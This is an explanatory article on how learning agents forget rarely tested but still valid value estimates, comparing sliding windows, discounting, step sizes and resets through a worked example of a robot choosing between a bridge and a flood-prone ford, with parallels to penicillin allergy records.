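# Forgetting of rarely tested but still valid values in learning agents

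## How learners track changing values, and why they forget

A learning agent is a program, machine or animal that uses the results of its past choices to make better ones. Many such agents store an estimate of how good each option is, called a value estimate, and revise it as results come in. An estimate that was right can become wrong when the world changes, so designers add a forgetting rule, which gives recent evidence more influence than old evidence.

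Age is an imperfect sign of error, though. Some estimates rest on old evidence only because the agent hasn't tested them lately, and they may still be correct. A typical example is the value of avoiding a danger, since an agent that stays away from the danger learns nothing more about it. A rule that discards old evidence can weaken these estimates along with the outdated ones. Versions of this problem occur in bandit theory, adaptive control, reinforcement learning, animal learning and the further training of language models.

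### Bandits, value estimates and regret

The simplest setting for the problem is the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), each with its own unknown distribution of payouts, and plays one machine per round. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, trace the idea to a 1933 paper on drug testing and list later uses such as pricing a new product and routing data over the internet. The gambler sees only what the chosen machine paid, not what the others would have paid in that round, and this restriction causes most of the trouble with rarely tested values.

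A natural value estimate is the average of the rewards that an option has paid so far. The agent does not have to store every reward to compute it. After each trial it can apply the update

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and the step size, α, is the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves. If α is 1/n on the nth trial, the estimate equals the plain average of all outcomes so far. For example, if the first nine trials average 4 and the tenth yields 14, the error is 10, the step size is 1/10, and the estimate moves to 5.

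An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate (a "greedy" agent) may abandon the best option for good after a few unlucky early rewards, so most methods also explore. The ε-greedy method picks an option at random in a small share ε of the rounds. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods instead add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and choose the option with the highest total. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t counts all rounds so far and n counts the trials of that option. The bonus shrinks whenever the agent tries the option and grows, ever more slowly, while the agent tries others, so a neglected option eventually gets another trial.

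Researchers usually score these methods by regret, which is the expected reward of always choosing the best option minus the expected reward of the options the agent chose. Choosing an option worth 3 on average when the best is worth 5 adds 2 to the regret. If the reward distributions never change, the regret of good methods grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T.

When rewards change, regret is measured against a stricter standard: an imaginary player who always chooses the option that is currently best. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that when rewards change abruptly at unknown times, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 for a million rounds, while log T, a growth rate achievable when rewards are fixed,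 is about 14. They also proved that a method with logarithmic regret under fixed rewards has regret of at least order T / log T once rewards change, which is close to a constant loss per round. Such a method tries inferior options so rarely that one of them can become the best long before the agent finds out.

Reinforcement learning extends the bandit problem to tasks in which an action also affects what the agent faces next. The agent is in some state (for a robot, perhaps its position, its battery charge and the weather), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. The value of an action in a state covers the immediate reward and also the later rewards to which the action leads, each multiplied by a discount γ for every step of delay. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps a table of these values and uses the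 same form of update as before:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action and r the reward. As Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note, the estimates provably converge to the right values if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The guarantee also assumes a fixed environment, and even then it does not cover a pair that the agent has stopped visiting.

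### Why a plain average reacts too slowly

For example, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 might choose between two options, A and B. Option A gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. Option B gives 0 for the first 2,000 rounds and 1 from then on. The agent correctly prefers A at first and tries B by chance in about one round out of 20, so it has seen B give 0 about 100 times by the time the reward changes.

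Every new trial of B gives a reward of 1, but the average also includes the 100 zeros. After 50 new trials the average is 50/150, or one third, and the agent still prefers A. The average passes 0.5 only on the 101st new trial. At one trial in 20 rounds, this takes about 2,020 rounds, roughly as long as the history before the change. The agent misses out on about 960 units of reward in that time.

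Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) use this construction in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* to show how badly full-history averages can fail. "Belief inertia" is their name for the delay that old observations cause. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that an ε-greedy agent with a plain average can have regret of at least T/8 after a single change, whatever the value of ε. Exploring more helps the agent discover sooner that B has improved, but it loses reward while A is still better and adds to the old zeros that later trials must outweigh.

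### The basic forgetting rules

The smallest fix is to keep the step size constant. With α = 0.1, each new trial of B reduces the weight of all earlier trials by a tenth, so the estimate passes 0.5 after seven new trials, or about 140 rounds instead of 2,020.

A sliding window is more abrupt. The agent computes its averages from only the last τ rounds, as in the sliding-window UCB method that Garivier and Moulines introduced. With a window of 200 rounds, the agent in the example has about ten trials of B to average at any time, and the new ones outnumber the old after roughly 100 rounds.

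Discounting has a similar effect, but old evidence fades gradually instead of dropping out all at once. Each round, the agent multiplies the weight of all past evidence by a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (Russac, Faury and colleagues, 2021) gives 1/(1 − λ) as a rough measure of how long the evidence lasts, which is 100 rounds for λ = 0.99. At that setting, evidence from before the change in B falls to half its original weight after 69 rounds.

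The choice between these rules matters most for options the agent seldom tries. Windows and discounts, in the forms just given, count every round, so the evidence about B loses influence even while the agent is choosing A. With a constant step size, the agent's estimate of B's value stays the same until it tries B again.

Resets discard all the learned estimates at once. Some methods reset on a schedule. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, analyse one that erases its history after a fixed number of rounds, and they note that regret builds up quickly just after each restart because the agent has to learn everything again. Other methods reset when they detect a change. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a statistical test to compare earlier and later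 rewards. If the test detects a shift in any of the records it monitors, the method restarts the learner from scratch and clears all of those records, including those for options that have not changed. Reinforcement learning uses the same methods, and *DARLING* (2026) lists discounting and windows, scheduled restarts, and restarts after detection as the field's main approaches to changing environments.

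Besbes and colleagues describe a tension between remembering and forgetting. An estimate from few observations is noisy, while one from many observations may be biased by rewards that no longer apply. With a constant step size of 0.1, for example, an estimate becomes about as precise as a plain average of 19 observations and then stops improving, even if the option's reward distribution stays the same for years. Tuning does not always solve the problem. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that, in problems with at most one change, standard sliding-window UCB has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3) for every window length, while another known method achieves roughly √T. Short windows force the agent to rebuild its confidence repeatedly, and long ones retain outdated rewards for too long.

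Some designs adjust the length of their memory as evidence comes in. *Dynamic Memory for Interpretable Sequential Optimisation* (Chennu, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes one built at Apple for choosing among versions of a service. The method lengthens its memory while the evidence is too weak to show whether the options differ, and begins to drop old data once the evidence reaches the confidence level set by the operator. This is sensible for a service with a steady stream of users, where fresh data can restore the confidence, but it means that the method starts discarding the evidence for a result as soon as it has established that result.

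An agent also needs evidence to detect a change, and its own choices determine which options it gets evidence about. An effective learner soon concentrates on the best option, so it can easily miss a change in the others. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore force their learner to try a chosen set of options at regular intervals. Zhang (2026) points out in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that low noise in the rewards makes estimation easier, but the agent must still monitor options that could improve while it is not trying them. The bandit literature mostly treats the loss from these extra trials as modest. That seems fair if a poor option gives slightly less reward than the best one, but much less so if trying it can destroy the equipment.

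### The bridge and the ford

A delivery robot has to cross a river once a day, by a bridge or by a ford. The bridge is slow and safe, with a payoff of 0. The ford is a shortcut worth +1 when it is dry. On one crossing in ten it floods, the robot loses its cargo and needs repair, and the payoff is −100. The mean payoff of the ford is therefore

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1

Suppose the robot learned this from 100 crossings of the ford, ten of them during floods. Its rewards add up to 90 − 1,000 = −910, so its value estimate is −9.1, which happens to be exactly right. The bridge is the better choice, and a greedy robot now takes it every day.

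With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, the robot would choose at random on one day in ten and so enter the ford on one day in 20, or about 18 times a year. It would lose about 166 units a year on those crossings on average, nearly all of it from one or two floods, so its owner leaves exploration off. The robot then adds one entry a day to its record of the bridge and none to its record of the ford.

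Psychologists and organisation theorists call this pattern the hot stove effect. An agent that avoids an option after bad results stops gathering the evidence that could correct a mistaken estimate, whereas an agent that overestimates an option keeps trying it and soon corrects the error. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that merely sampling an option less after a bad start is enough to produce underestimation. In one of his examples, the true mean payoff is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is not. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of such learners end up with an average below zero.

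Denrell is concerned with overly pessimistic beliefs that survive because nobody checks them. The robot's estimate of the ford has survived for the same reason, but it is accurate. The robot cannot tell from its own record whether an unchecked estimate is accurate or too pessimistic, because the record stops in both cases.

The robot has now gone 365 days without crossing the ford, and the river still floods as often as before. What happens to the value of −9.1 under rules designed to discard old evidence?

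## When a value without recent confirmation is still valid

Whether forgetting harms the robot depends on what it ought to believe about the ford after a year away. Its value of −9.1 is unconfirmed, because no recent result supports it. But the value is outdated only if the river has changed, and the river can stay the same while the robot's evidence gets older.

Suppose two towns own identical robots, each with the same record of 100 crossings of a ford, averaging −9.1. Thirty days after the last crossing, engineers in one town finish a dam upstream and the ford never floods again, while nothing changes in the other town. Both robots take the bridge every day, so a year after their last crossing their records are still identical. The correct value of the ford is now +1 in the town with the dam and still −9.1 in the other. Any rule that computes the value from the record alone gives both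 robots the same answer, so it is wrong in at least one town. To do better, a robot needs other information, such as a sighting of the dam, a report from someone who uses the ford, or general knowledge of how long such dangers last.

### Why evidence stops arriving

Sometimes the relevant situation is rare. A robot may have learned to halve its speed when a certain bridge is icy, but the bridge freezes only once in five years. Between freezes, the robot gets no evidence about that habit, however much it explores, because it can't make the bridge freeze.

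In other cases the agent gets no new evidence about an option because it avoids that option, as the robot does with the ford. Doctors likewise give other antibiotics to a patient with a record of penicillin allergy, so neither the doctor nor the patient finds out whether the allergy is still there.

Obeying a constraint has a similar effect. Suppose the bridge can carry 50 kg and the robot always loads less. After 1,000 crossings it has never broken a plank, and a learner that estimates the risk of breakage from recent crossings would put it near zero. This case is more deceptive than the ford because the record keeps growing and seems reassuring. But none of those crossings involved an overload, so they provide no evidence of what one would do.

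An observation should change a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false, or the reverse. A robot on the bridge can't see the ford, so it will see no floods there whether or not the ford still floods. Seeing none is therefore no reason to think that the danger has gone. Fifty dry crossings of the ford would be strong evidence that it has, because if floods still came on one crossing in ten, the chance of such a run would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

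### How fast confidence should fall

The robot's confidence should still decline a little, because some dangers do end. Suppose the danger at the ford ends for good with a small probability h each day, whatever the robot does. It lasts through one day with probability 1 − h, so

P(danger remains after n days) = (1 − h)^n

*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the best way to update a belief when the truth can switch between two alternatives at a fixed rate h, called the hazard rate. The learner first discounts its earlier belief by an amount that depends on h, then adds the new evidence. When no evidence arrives, the learner only discounts, and how fast it should do so depends on how often the truth switches.

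The robot also has to weigh what it could gain or lose. Let b be the gain from crossing if the danger has gone, and C the expected net loss from crossing if it has not. With P as the probability that the danger remains, a crossing pays on average when

(1 − P) × b > P × C, which is the same as P < b / (b + C)

The same formula appears in the theory of medical decisions. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a rule that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The robot's avoidance corresponds to treatment, with the lost shortcut, b, as its harm and the loss it prevents, C, as its benefit, so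 the threshold is again b/(b + C).

At the ford, b is 1 and C is 9.1, so the threshold is 1/10.1, or 9.9%. If h is 0.001, such dangers last 1,000 days on average, and the probability of danger falls below the threshold after about 2,300 days, more than six years. After the robot's 365 days, the probability is still 69%, and a crossing has an expected payoff of about −6. The robot's value should have moved from −9.1 to −6 over the year, and the bridge is still clearly the better route.

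If floods did enough damage to make C 1,000, the threshold would be 1/1,001 and the wait about 6,900 days, or nearly 19 years. A loss 110 times as large only triples the wait because the probability of danger shrinks exponentially over time.

A 200-day window drops the last result from the ford after 200 days, whether C is 9.1 or 1,000. There is then still an 82% chance that the danger exists. A 200-day wait would be right only if dangers lasted an average of 87 days when C is 9.1, or 29 days when C is 1,000.

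These figures assume that the robot knows the hazard rate, which is optimistic because some dangers pass in a week and others never do. If the robot knows only that the rate averages 0.001 and assumes an exponential distribution, in which low rates are more likely than high ones, the probability that the danger remains after n days is 1/(1 + 0.001n). *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* describes the same type of curve, which the evolutionary theorist Sozou proposed for people's confidence that they will receive a delayed reward. The curve flattens because the dangers that remain after a long time are mostly the lasting kind. Under this assumption, the wait is 9,100 days when C is 9.1 and a million days when C is 1,000.

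The figures also assume that the danger never returns. If floods are as likely to start again as to stop, the probability of danger never falls below one half, and a single crossing is not worthwhile however long the agent waits. If an absent danger has a chance g per day of returning, the probability settles at g/(g + h). This is below the threshold only if g < h × b/C, so when C is 9.1, dangers must return at less than about a ninth of the rate at which they end.

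### What a test would teach

All these sums include the payoff of one crossing but leave out the value of what the robot would learn from it. This is a serious omission, because a robot that found that the ford was safe could use it every day from then on.

Suppose the robot starts crossing again after 365 days and returns permanently to the bridge at the first flood. If the danger has gone, it gains 1 a day for the rest of its service. If the danger remains, it makes ten crossings on average, the last of them in a flood, and loses 91 in total. Given the 69% chance of danger, the trial is worthwhile if the robot has more than about 206 days of service left. A deliberate test can therefore be justified years before day 2,300 when the loss is moderate. When C is 1,000, the expected loss from the trial is 10,000, and the robot would need another 22,700 days, or 62 years, of service to justify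 it.

Crossing is also a poor test, because nine crossings in ten are dry even if the danger remains. One dry crossing lowers the probability of danger only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and it takes 29 in a row to bring it below 9.9%. *Information-Gathering in Latent Bandits* (Galozy and Nowaczyk, 2022) studies agents that have to work out which of several hidden states they are in. In one example, a service recommends films from three genres. Two earn similar, high rewards in both possible states, so a service that recommends only those can go a long time without learning which state it is in. The third does well in one state and badly in the other, so a few recommendations from it reveal the state almost at once, though the service gives up some reward by making them.

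The robot's owner could look for a test that is as informative as a crossing but much safer, such as a depth gauge that the robot can read from the bridge. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) allows for this by giving tests a separate threshold based on their reliability and risks, so a safer and more reliable test is worth doing earlier.

Animals face the same problem when food sources change. In *Tracking a fluctuating environment*, Shettleworth, Krebs and colleagues (1988) gave pigeons a choice between a site with a steady, moderate chance of food and one whose chance switched at random between high and low. The pigeons tracked the changes and got nearly as much food as possible, although the details of their sampling did not match the researchers' optimal model. A pigeon that made a wasted visit lost only a chance of food at the other site,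 so we can infer little from this result about how often to test a danger.

### The argument for discounting old evidence

The case for forgetting starts with learners that assume a fixed world. Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022), in *BAM*, had several Bayesian learners estimate a probability that swung between 0.2 and 0.8 over every 100 steps. The learner that weighted all past data equally settled near the average and became extremely confident in it, even though the true value kept changing. The usual solution is to discount old data, which is attractive because the designer doesn't need to know what will change or when.

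In that experiment, though, the false confidence came from data that kept arriving. An option that the agent has stopped trying produces no data, so the agent's confidence in its value doesn't grow. To justify discounting such a value merely because it is old, the argument needs four premises:

- Values change at similar rates.
- Silence suggests change.
- Keeping a wrong value costs as much as losing a right one.
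- Relearning a lost value is cheap.

Using a single window or forgetting factor means assuming that everything the agent knows changes at the same rate. This may be reasonable for ten advertisements that compete for the same audience, but it is much less reasonable for a robot that has to remember both this week's roadworks, which end in days, and how a river behaves, which may stay the same for centuries. Designers tend to tune the forgetting factor on values that produce plenty of data, and the same factor then causes the agent to forget values that produce none. Nassar and colleagues add that conditions often return, and a learner that has discarded its old data must then treat a familiar situation as new.

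The absence of a signal suggests that something has changed when the agent would normally expect one. If a sensor reports every hour that it is working, a day without reports is a good reason to inspect it. But when an agent avoids a dangerous ford or obeys a weight limit, it expects no signal whether or not the danger remains, so the absence of one is not evidence that the danger has gone.

A better argument for distrusting avoided options is that agents abandon some of them through bad luck, but this is a reason to distrust small samples, however recent they are. A robot that met a flood on its first crossing would value the ford at −100 and might never return, even if floods came only once in 1,000 crossings and the ford was well worth using. The robot in the example made 100 crossings and met ten floods. A ford worth using would flood at most once in 101 crossings, and the chance of ten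 floods in 100 would then be less than one in a million. That evidence was strong when the robot stopped crossing, and age alone does not make it less representative of the river as it was then.

When a danger is involved, needless avoidance and mistaken risk-taking rarely do equal harm. The robot loses 1 a day by avoiding the ford needlessly, but a mistaken crossing loses it 9.1 on average and 100 in a flood. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that people with limited time to think should give extra weight to the most important possible consequences, even if that means giving less to more probable ones. The same reasoning seems to apply to limited memory. A robot that kept only its last ten crossings would have a 35% chance of remembering no flood, and it would then value the ford at +1. This asymmetry is the basis of proposals to exempt safety values from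 forgetting. The asymmetry has limits, however, because needless avoidance can go on for years, and the robot loses as much in 100 days of it as in one flood.

Having to relearn a forgotten option does little harm if it only lowers reward slightly for a few rounds. At the ford, the agent loses an average of 91 in reward before the first flood corrects the mistake. On the icy bridge, the robot would have to relearn its safe speed during the next frost, when it already needs to know it, and an agent can't relearn anything from an accident that destroys it.

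### Caution that has outlived its reason

Keeping every old warning can also do harm, as penicillin allergy records show. The CDC fact sheet *Is it Really a Penicillin Allergy?* reports that about 10% of US patients say they have had an allergic reaction to a penicillin, but fewer than 1% of the population are truly allergic. Some of these records were wrong from the start. *Beyond delabeling* explains that many childhood rashes blamed on antibiotics occur during viral infections, and the allergy label can then influence prescriptions for years. Other records were correct when made but are now out of date, because about 80% of people with the antibody-driven type of penicillin allergy lose their sensitivity after ten years, according to the CDC. If the rate of loss is constant, h is about 15% a year, or 0.00044 a day, which is a little under half the rate in the ford example.

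Patients with a penicillin allergy label receive drugs that are often less effective and more toxic. *Pharmacist-led penicillin allergy interventions and delabeling outcomes* reports that studies associate this treatment with resistant bacteria, longer hospital stays and higher mortality. Some of the difference may arise because patients with labels are less healthy to begin with, but avoiding penicillin needlessly clearly does some harm.

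A careful test can correct such a record at low risk. Le, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions*, studied 169 patients who had had hives, swelling, breathing trouble or anaphylaxis (a severe whole-body reaction) after taking a penicillin at least ten years earlier. Hospital staff gave each patient 25 mg of amoxicillin, a penicillin, then 250 mg after 15 minutes, and watched for another hour with emergency drugs at hand. In total, 159 patients (94.1%) tolerated the drug, and the other ten had mild reactions. Nobody needed epinephrine, the main emergency treatment for anaphylaxis.

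With a group of this size, the true rate of severe reactions could still be almost 2%, so the supervision matters. It lowers C, which raises the threshold b/(b + C) and makes a test worthwhile at a higher probability of danger. However, the CDC advises against any such test for people who have had certain other severe reactions, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a life-threatening skin condition. They should not take the drug again, however long ago the reaction was.

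Even a test that disproves an old value does not always remove it. *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label* notes that patients who test negative sometimes keep their allergy label or get it back by mistake.

The hot stove effect also preserves undeserved bad reputations. The classic illustration is the cat in Twain's *Following the Equator* that once sat on a hot stove lid and now avoids cold lids as well as hot ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that the effect creates a bias against risky and new options in particular. Variable results make a bad start more likely. In Denrell's example of a bad start leading to a smaller sample, raising the standard deviation of the payoffs from 1 to 5 increases the average underestimate from 0.141 to 0.705.

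Denrell proved that this bias also affects learners that give more weight to recent results by using a constant step size, because their estimates still change only when they try the option again. Ideal Bayesian learners are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option if a good first impression leads them to sample it more.

Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, tested how long a false impression lasts in people. They gave about 300 participants two bags with identical mixtures of coloured balls. Participants first saw 12 draws from one bag and four from the other, which on average misled them into linking the more common colour with the bag they had seen more often. They then made 84 draws of their own, in which balls of one colour cost them money. When only a quarter of the balls were that colour, participants still believed at the end that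 the mixtures differed by 7 percentage points, down from 9 at the start. When three quarters were, the believed difference shrank from 14 points to 1, probably because frequent losses drove people to try both bags.

In a similar experiment with gains instead of losses, the false impression faded to 4 points or less, too little to distinguish from zero. Vanlooy and colleagues conclude that the wish to avoid losses helps preserve mistaken beliefs. But the difference between 7 points and 4 is small, and the figures come from separate experiments.

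Forgetting can help in such cases. Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when learners adapt more slowly, less precisely or with less reliable recall, because they are more willing to try risky and new activities. But they also persist longer with options that really are bad. A robot that forgot what it had learned about the ford would discover the benefit of the dam in one town but drive back into the floods in the other.

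## What windows, discounting and large step sizes remove

A forgetting rule can damage two parts of a stored value: the estimate, which is −9.1 for the ford, and the weight of evidence behind it, usually a count of trials. This count determines how far the next result moves the estimate and, in many algorithms, how soon the agent tries the option again. The basic rules differ in which part they damage and when.

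### A shared window

In the sliding-window method of Garivier and Moulines, the agent computes two figures for each option from the last τ rounds:

N = number of those rounds in which the agent chose the option

mean = total reward from the option in those rounds / N

All options share the window, so each day on the bridge pushes out an older day. After 200 days, a 200-day window contains only bridge crossings. For the ford, N is 0 and the mean, 0/0, is undefined. The robot has lost both the ford's value of −9.1 and any record that it ever crossed there.

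The programmer must then decide what an empty record means. If it means a value of 0, the ford ties with the bridge. If the robot ignores options without data, it never returns to the ford or discovers a dam. UCB methods treat a count of zero as unlimited uncertainty and try the option at once.

A greedy robot may go back even sooner, because old results leave the window one at a time. Unless the robot's very last crossing was a flood, which has a chance of one in ten, all the floods leave the window before the last dry crossings do. For at least a day, the record of the ford then consists only of dry crossings and averages +1, so the robot returns. (Many deep reinforcement learning systems train from a replay buffer, which is a window of this kind.)

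### Discounting

A discounting agent stores a reward sum S and a count N for each option. In every round it multiplies both by the forgetting factor λ, for every option, and then updates the one it chose:

S ← λS + reward, N ← λN + 1

When an option is not chosen, discounting multiplies its total S and its count N by the same factor, and nothing is added to either. Its mean, S/N, therefore stays the same while the count falls.

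Suppose the robot crosses the ford on 50 days in a row with λ = 0.99. The count is then

N = (1 − 0.99^50) / (1 − 0.99) = 39.5

After 500 idle days, the count has fallen to 39.5 × 0.99^500, or 0.26. The next crossing adds 1 to the count, so that single result gets 1/1.26, or about 79%, of the weight in the new estimate.

If the discounted mean was −9.1, one dry crossing straight after the 50 would have moved it to about −8.9. After the 500 idle days, one dry crossing moves it to about −1.1. Making the estimate positive would have taken 152 dry crossings in a row before the break, but takes only three after it. If the ford still floods, the chance of a run of 152 is about one in nine million, and the chance of a run of three is 73%. Someone who inspected only the robot's stored estimates during the break would see −9.1 throughout and find nothing wrong.

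The discounted counts of all options sum to at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 here. The options therefore share a fixed amount of memory, and an option the agent uses every day eventually takes up almost all of it.

*Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) applies discounting to Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a probability distribution for each option's value, draws a random number from each, and chooses the option with the highest draw. Raj and Kalyani show that while an option goes untried, its distribution keeps the same mean but grows in variance. Its draws therefore spread out, and the agent becomes more likely to try it again.

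However, the derivation neglects the starting counts, which do not fade. Each trial succeeds or fails, and the standard method starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An option with discounted counts of 4 successes and 36 failures then has an estimated success rate of 5/42, or 12%. After 500 idle rounds at λ = 0.99, the counts are 0.03 and 0.24, and the estimate is 1.03/2.26, or 45%. Once the real evidence has faded, the starting counts determine the estimate, so a poor option looks average.

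### Decay towards a default

Some learners are designed to do this. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes Forgetful Q-learning, a method by Toyama and colleagues in which the values of unchosen options drift towards a default at a fixed rate. With φ for that rate, the update for an idle option is

estimate ← estimate + φ × (default − estimate)

A related method, Forgetful-Bayes, mixes some of the learner's initial beliefs back into its current ones at every step.

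For the ford, the effect depends heavily on the default. With a default of 0 and φ = 0.01, the estimate rises from −9.1 to −0.23 in 365 days, and a greedy robot stays on the bridge, but by a small margin. With a default of +1, the estimate turns positive on day 231, and the robot drives back into the river without any new evidence. A default of −20 would lower the estimate with every idle day.

This rule can nonetheless give the correct expected payoff on every day. The previous section assumed that the danger ends with probability h each day and that a safe ford is worth +1, so the rule is exact if the default is +1 and φ equals h. For h = 0.001, the expected payoff after a year is −6, as before. The robot with φ = 0.01 decays the value ten times too fast. When it returns on day 231, there is still a 79% chance that the danger exists.

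Discounting is also justified when values drift back towards a long-run average while random shocks push them away from it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) describes Thompson sampling for options with such values. The correct estimate gives old data geometrically less weight and moves towards the average when recent observations are few. Ice cream sales at a beach may behave this way, unlike the flood rate of a river that floods as often as it did a century ago.

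### A constant step size

A constant step size moves the estimate by a fraction α of the prediction error, and only when the agent tries the option. After a year or a century away, the robot still values the ford at −9.1. The weakness of this rule appears when the robot uses the ford again, perhaps because the bridge is closed for repairs. After n dry crossings in a row the estimate is

1 − 10.1 × (1 − α)^n

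With α = 0.5 the estimate is −0.26 after three dry crossings and +0.37 after four. Even if the ford floods as often as ever, the chance of four dry crossings in a row is 0.9^4, or 0.66, so a four-day repair is more likely than not to end with the robot preferring the ford. With α = 0.05 the estimate turns positive only after 46 dry crossings in a row, which has a probability of 0.008.

A large step size also makes the estimate overreact to bad results. With α = 0.5, a flood on the first of those crossings would lower the estimate from −9.1 to −54.6. At that setting, the last four results carry 94% of the weight in the estimate, and four results are too few to distinguish an event that happens once in ten crossings from one that happens once in a thousand.

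### Elapsed time and an option's own trials

With decay to a default, shared windows or discounting, an option's value is forgotten as time passes, whether or not the agent tries the option. Forgetting depends only on the option's own trials if the agent uses a constant step size, a separate window for each option, or a reset limited to one option.

The table applies several rules to the robot's record of 100 crossings with a value of −9.1, followed by 365 days on the bridge. The last column shows how many dry crossings in a row would then make the value positive.

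| Rule | Value after 365 idle days | Dry crossings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all crossings | −9.1 | 911 |
| Shared window of 200 days | none | 1 |
| Discounting, λ = 0.99 | −9.1 | 14 |
| Decay of 1% a day towards +1 | +0.74 | 0 |
| Constant step size, α = 0.05 | −9.1 | 46 |
| Constant step size, α = 0.5 | −9.1 | 4 |
| Window of the ford's own last 20 crossings, two of them floods | −9.1 | at most 20 |

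Rules that count an option's own trials preserve its value while the agent isn't choosing it, but a large step size or a short window erases that value soon after the agent starts choosing it again.

The right way of counting depends on the option. Bandit researchers call an option rested if its value changes only when the agent uses it, like a tool that wears out, and restless if its value changes by itself, like a river. Raj and Kalyani compare their method, which discounts every option in every round, with the earlier Dynamic Thompson Sampling, which discounts only the option just played. The earlier method suits rested options, but an agent using it can miss an improvement in a neglected restless option if its favourite stays the same, as happens to the robot in the town with the dam.

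A rule that counts elapsed time does better there, but it weakens sound and outdated beliefs at the same rate. In a simulation in *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026), a learner with a fixed decay rate recovered from a change after 6.31 interactions on average, against 8.00 for a learner that never forgot. However, the beliefs it retained had a worse signal-to-noise ratio, at 0.614 against 0.666, because decay removed good and bad beliefs alike.

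### A comparison of discounting and windows

Chen (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, set out to compare discounting with windows, and in doing so tested both ways of counting. Chen built two simulated problems from real data. In the first, the options were nine groups of film viewers, and choosing a group returned one of its members' ratings, from one to five stars. In the second, the options were 80 fashion products from an online shop, and the reward was 1 if a customer clicked and 0 otherwise.

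Chen ran every algorithm three times in each of three scenarios, for 100,000 steps per run. In the first scenario, nothing changed. In the second, the two best options swapped rewards with the two worst at four points. In the third, similar swaps happened gradually, over two periods of 10,000 steps. The table gives the average regret at the end, so lower figures are better.

| Algorithm | Films: fixed | Films: abrupt | Films: gradual | Fashion: fixed | Fashion: abrupt | Fashion: gradual |
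|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB without forgetting | 4,718 | 5,763 | 5,612 | 2,175 | 2,180 | 2,177 |
| Discounted UCB | 5,289 | 6,377 | 6,126 | 2,183 | 2,189 | 2,185 |
| Windowed UCB | 1,525 | 4,299 | 2,473 | 2,157 | 1,772 | 1,970 |

Chen concludes that discounting is fundamentally flawed because the counts of neglected options keep shrinking, so the agent has to keep trying them and its regret grows at a steady rate even if nothing changes. The mechanism is real, but Chen's results are weak evidence for it. In the fixed fashion problem, Chen's main example, the algorithm without forgetting did almost exactly as badly as the one with discounting. Clicks were so rare that the algorithms probably could not tell the products apart. In the fixed film problem, discounting added 571 to the regret, but the standard deviations across the three runs were 530 and 628.

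The windowed algorithm's advantage on films is too large to be noise. But Chen gave each option its own window, so results from a popular option could not push out those from a rarely chosen one, while the discounting ran on elapsed time. The comparison therefore changed both the method of forgetting and whether each option was forgotten separately, and it included no shared window to separate the two effects. Chen also set the window length from the number of upcoming changes, which a real agent would not know, and does not report the forgetting factor.

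The windowed algorithm did much better than plain UCB even when the rewards were fixed, so no results were outdated. Its formula suggests that the separate windows helped largely by making the agent stop testing other options. The uncertainty bonus depends on how many results the windows contain. Once the favourite's window is full, choosing the favourite again changes no option's bonus, so the agent has little reason to try the others unless the favourite's recent rewards drop. Plain UCB keeps raising the bonuses of neglected options and so continues to test them.

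That would be a disadvantage if a neglected option improved while the favourite stayed the same. Chen's scenarios never include this case. In every swap, the best options became the worst, so an agent could detect the change from its favourite's rewards.

### What repeated testing costs

UCB methods are optimistic: they score an option by the highest value it could plausibly have. For the sliding-window version, Garivier and Moulines use the score

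mean + B × √(ξ × ln τ / N)

once the first τ rounds have passed. B is the range of possible rewards, and ξ is a constant that sets how much the agent explores. As N falls towards zero, the bonus grows without limit, however bad the mean was. The agent must therefore try every option at least about once in each stretch of τ rounds. With a shared window of 500 steps, that means at least about 200 trials of each option in 100,000 steps.

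Suppose 100 delivery robots share one record and make 100,000 crossings in 1,000 days. With a 500-crossing window, they would take the ford at least 200 times. If the ford still floods one time in ten, they would meet about 20 floods and lose 1,820 units of reward overall. They would also lose each result 500 crossings later, when it drops out of the window.

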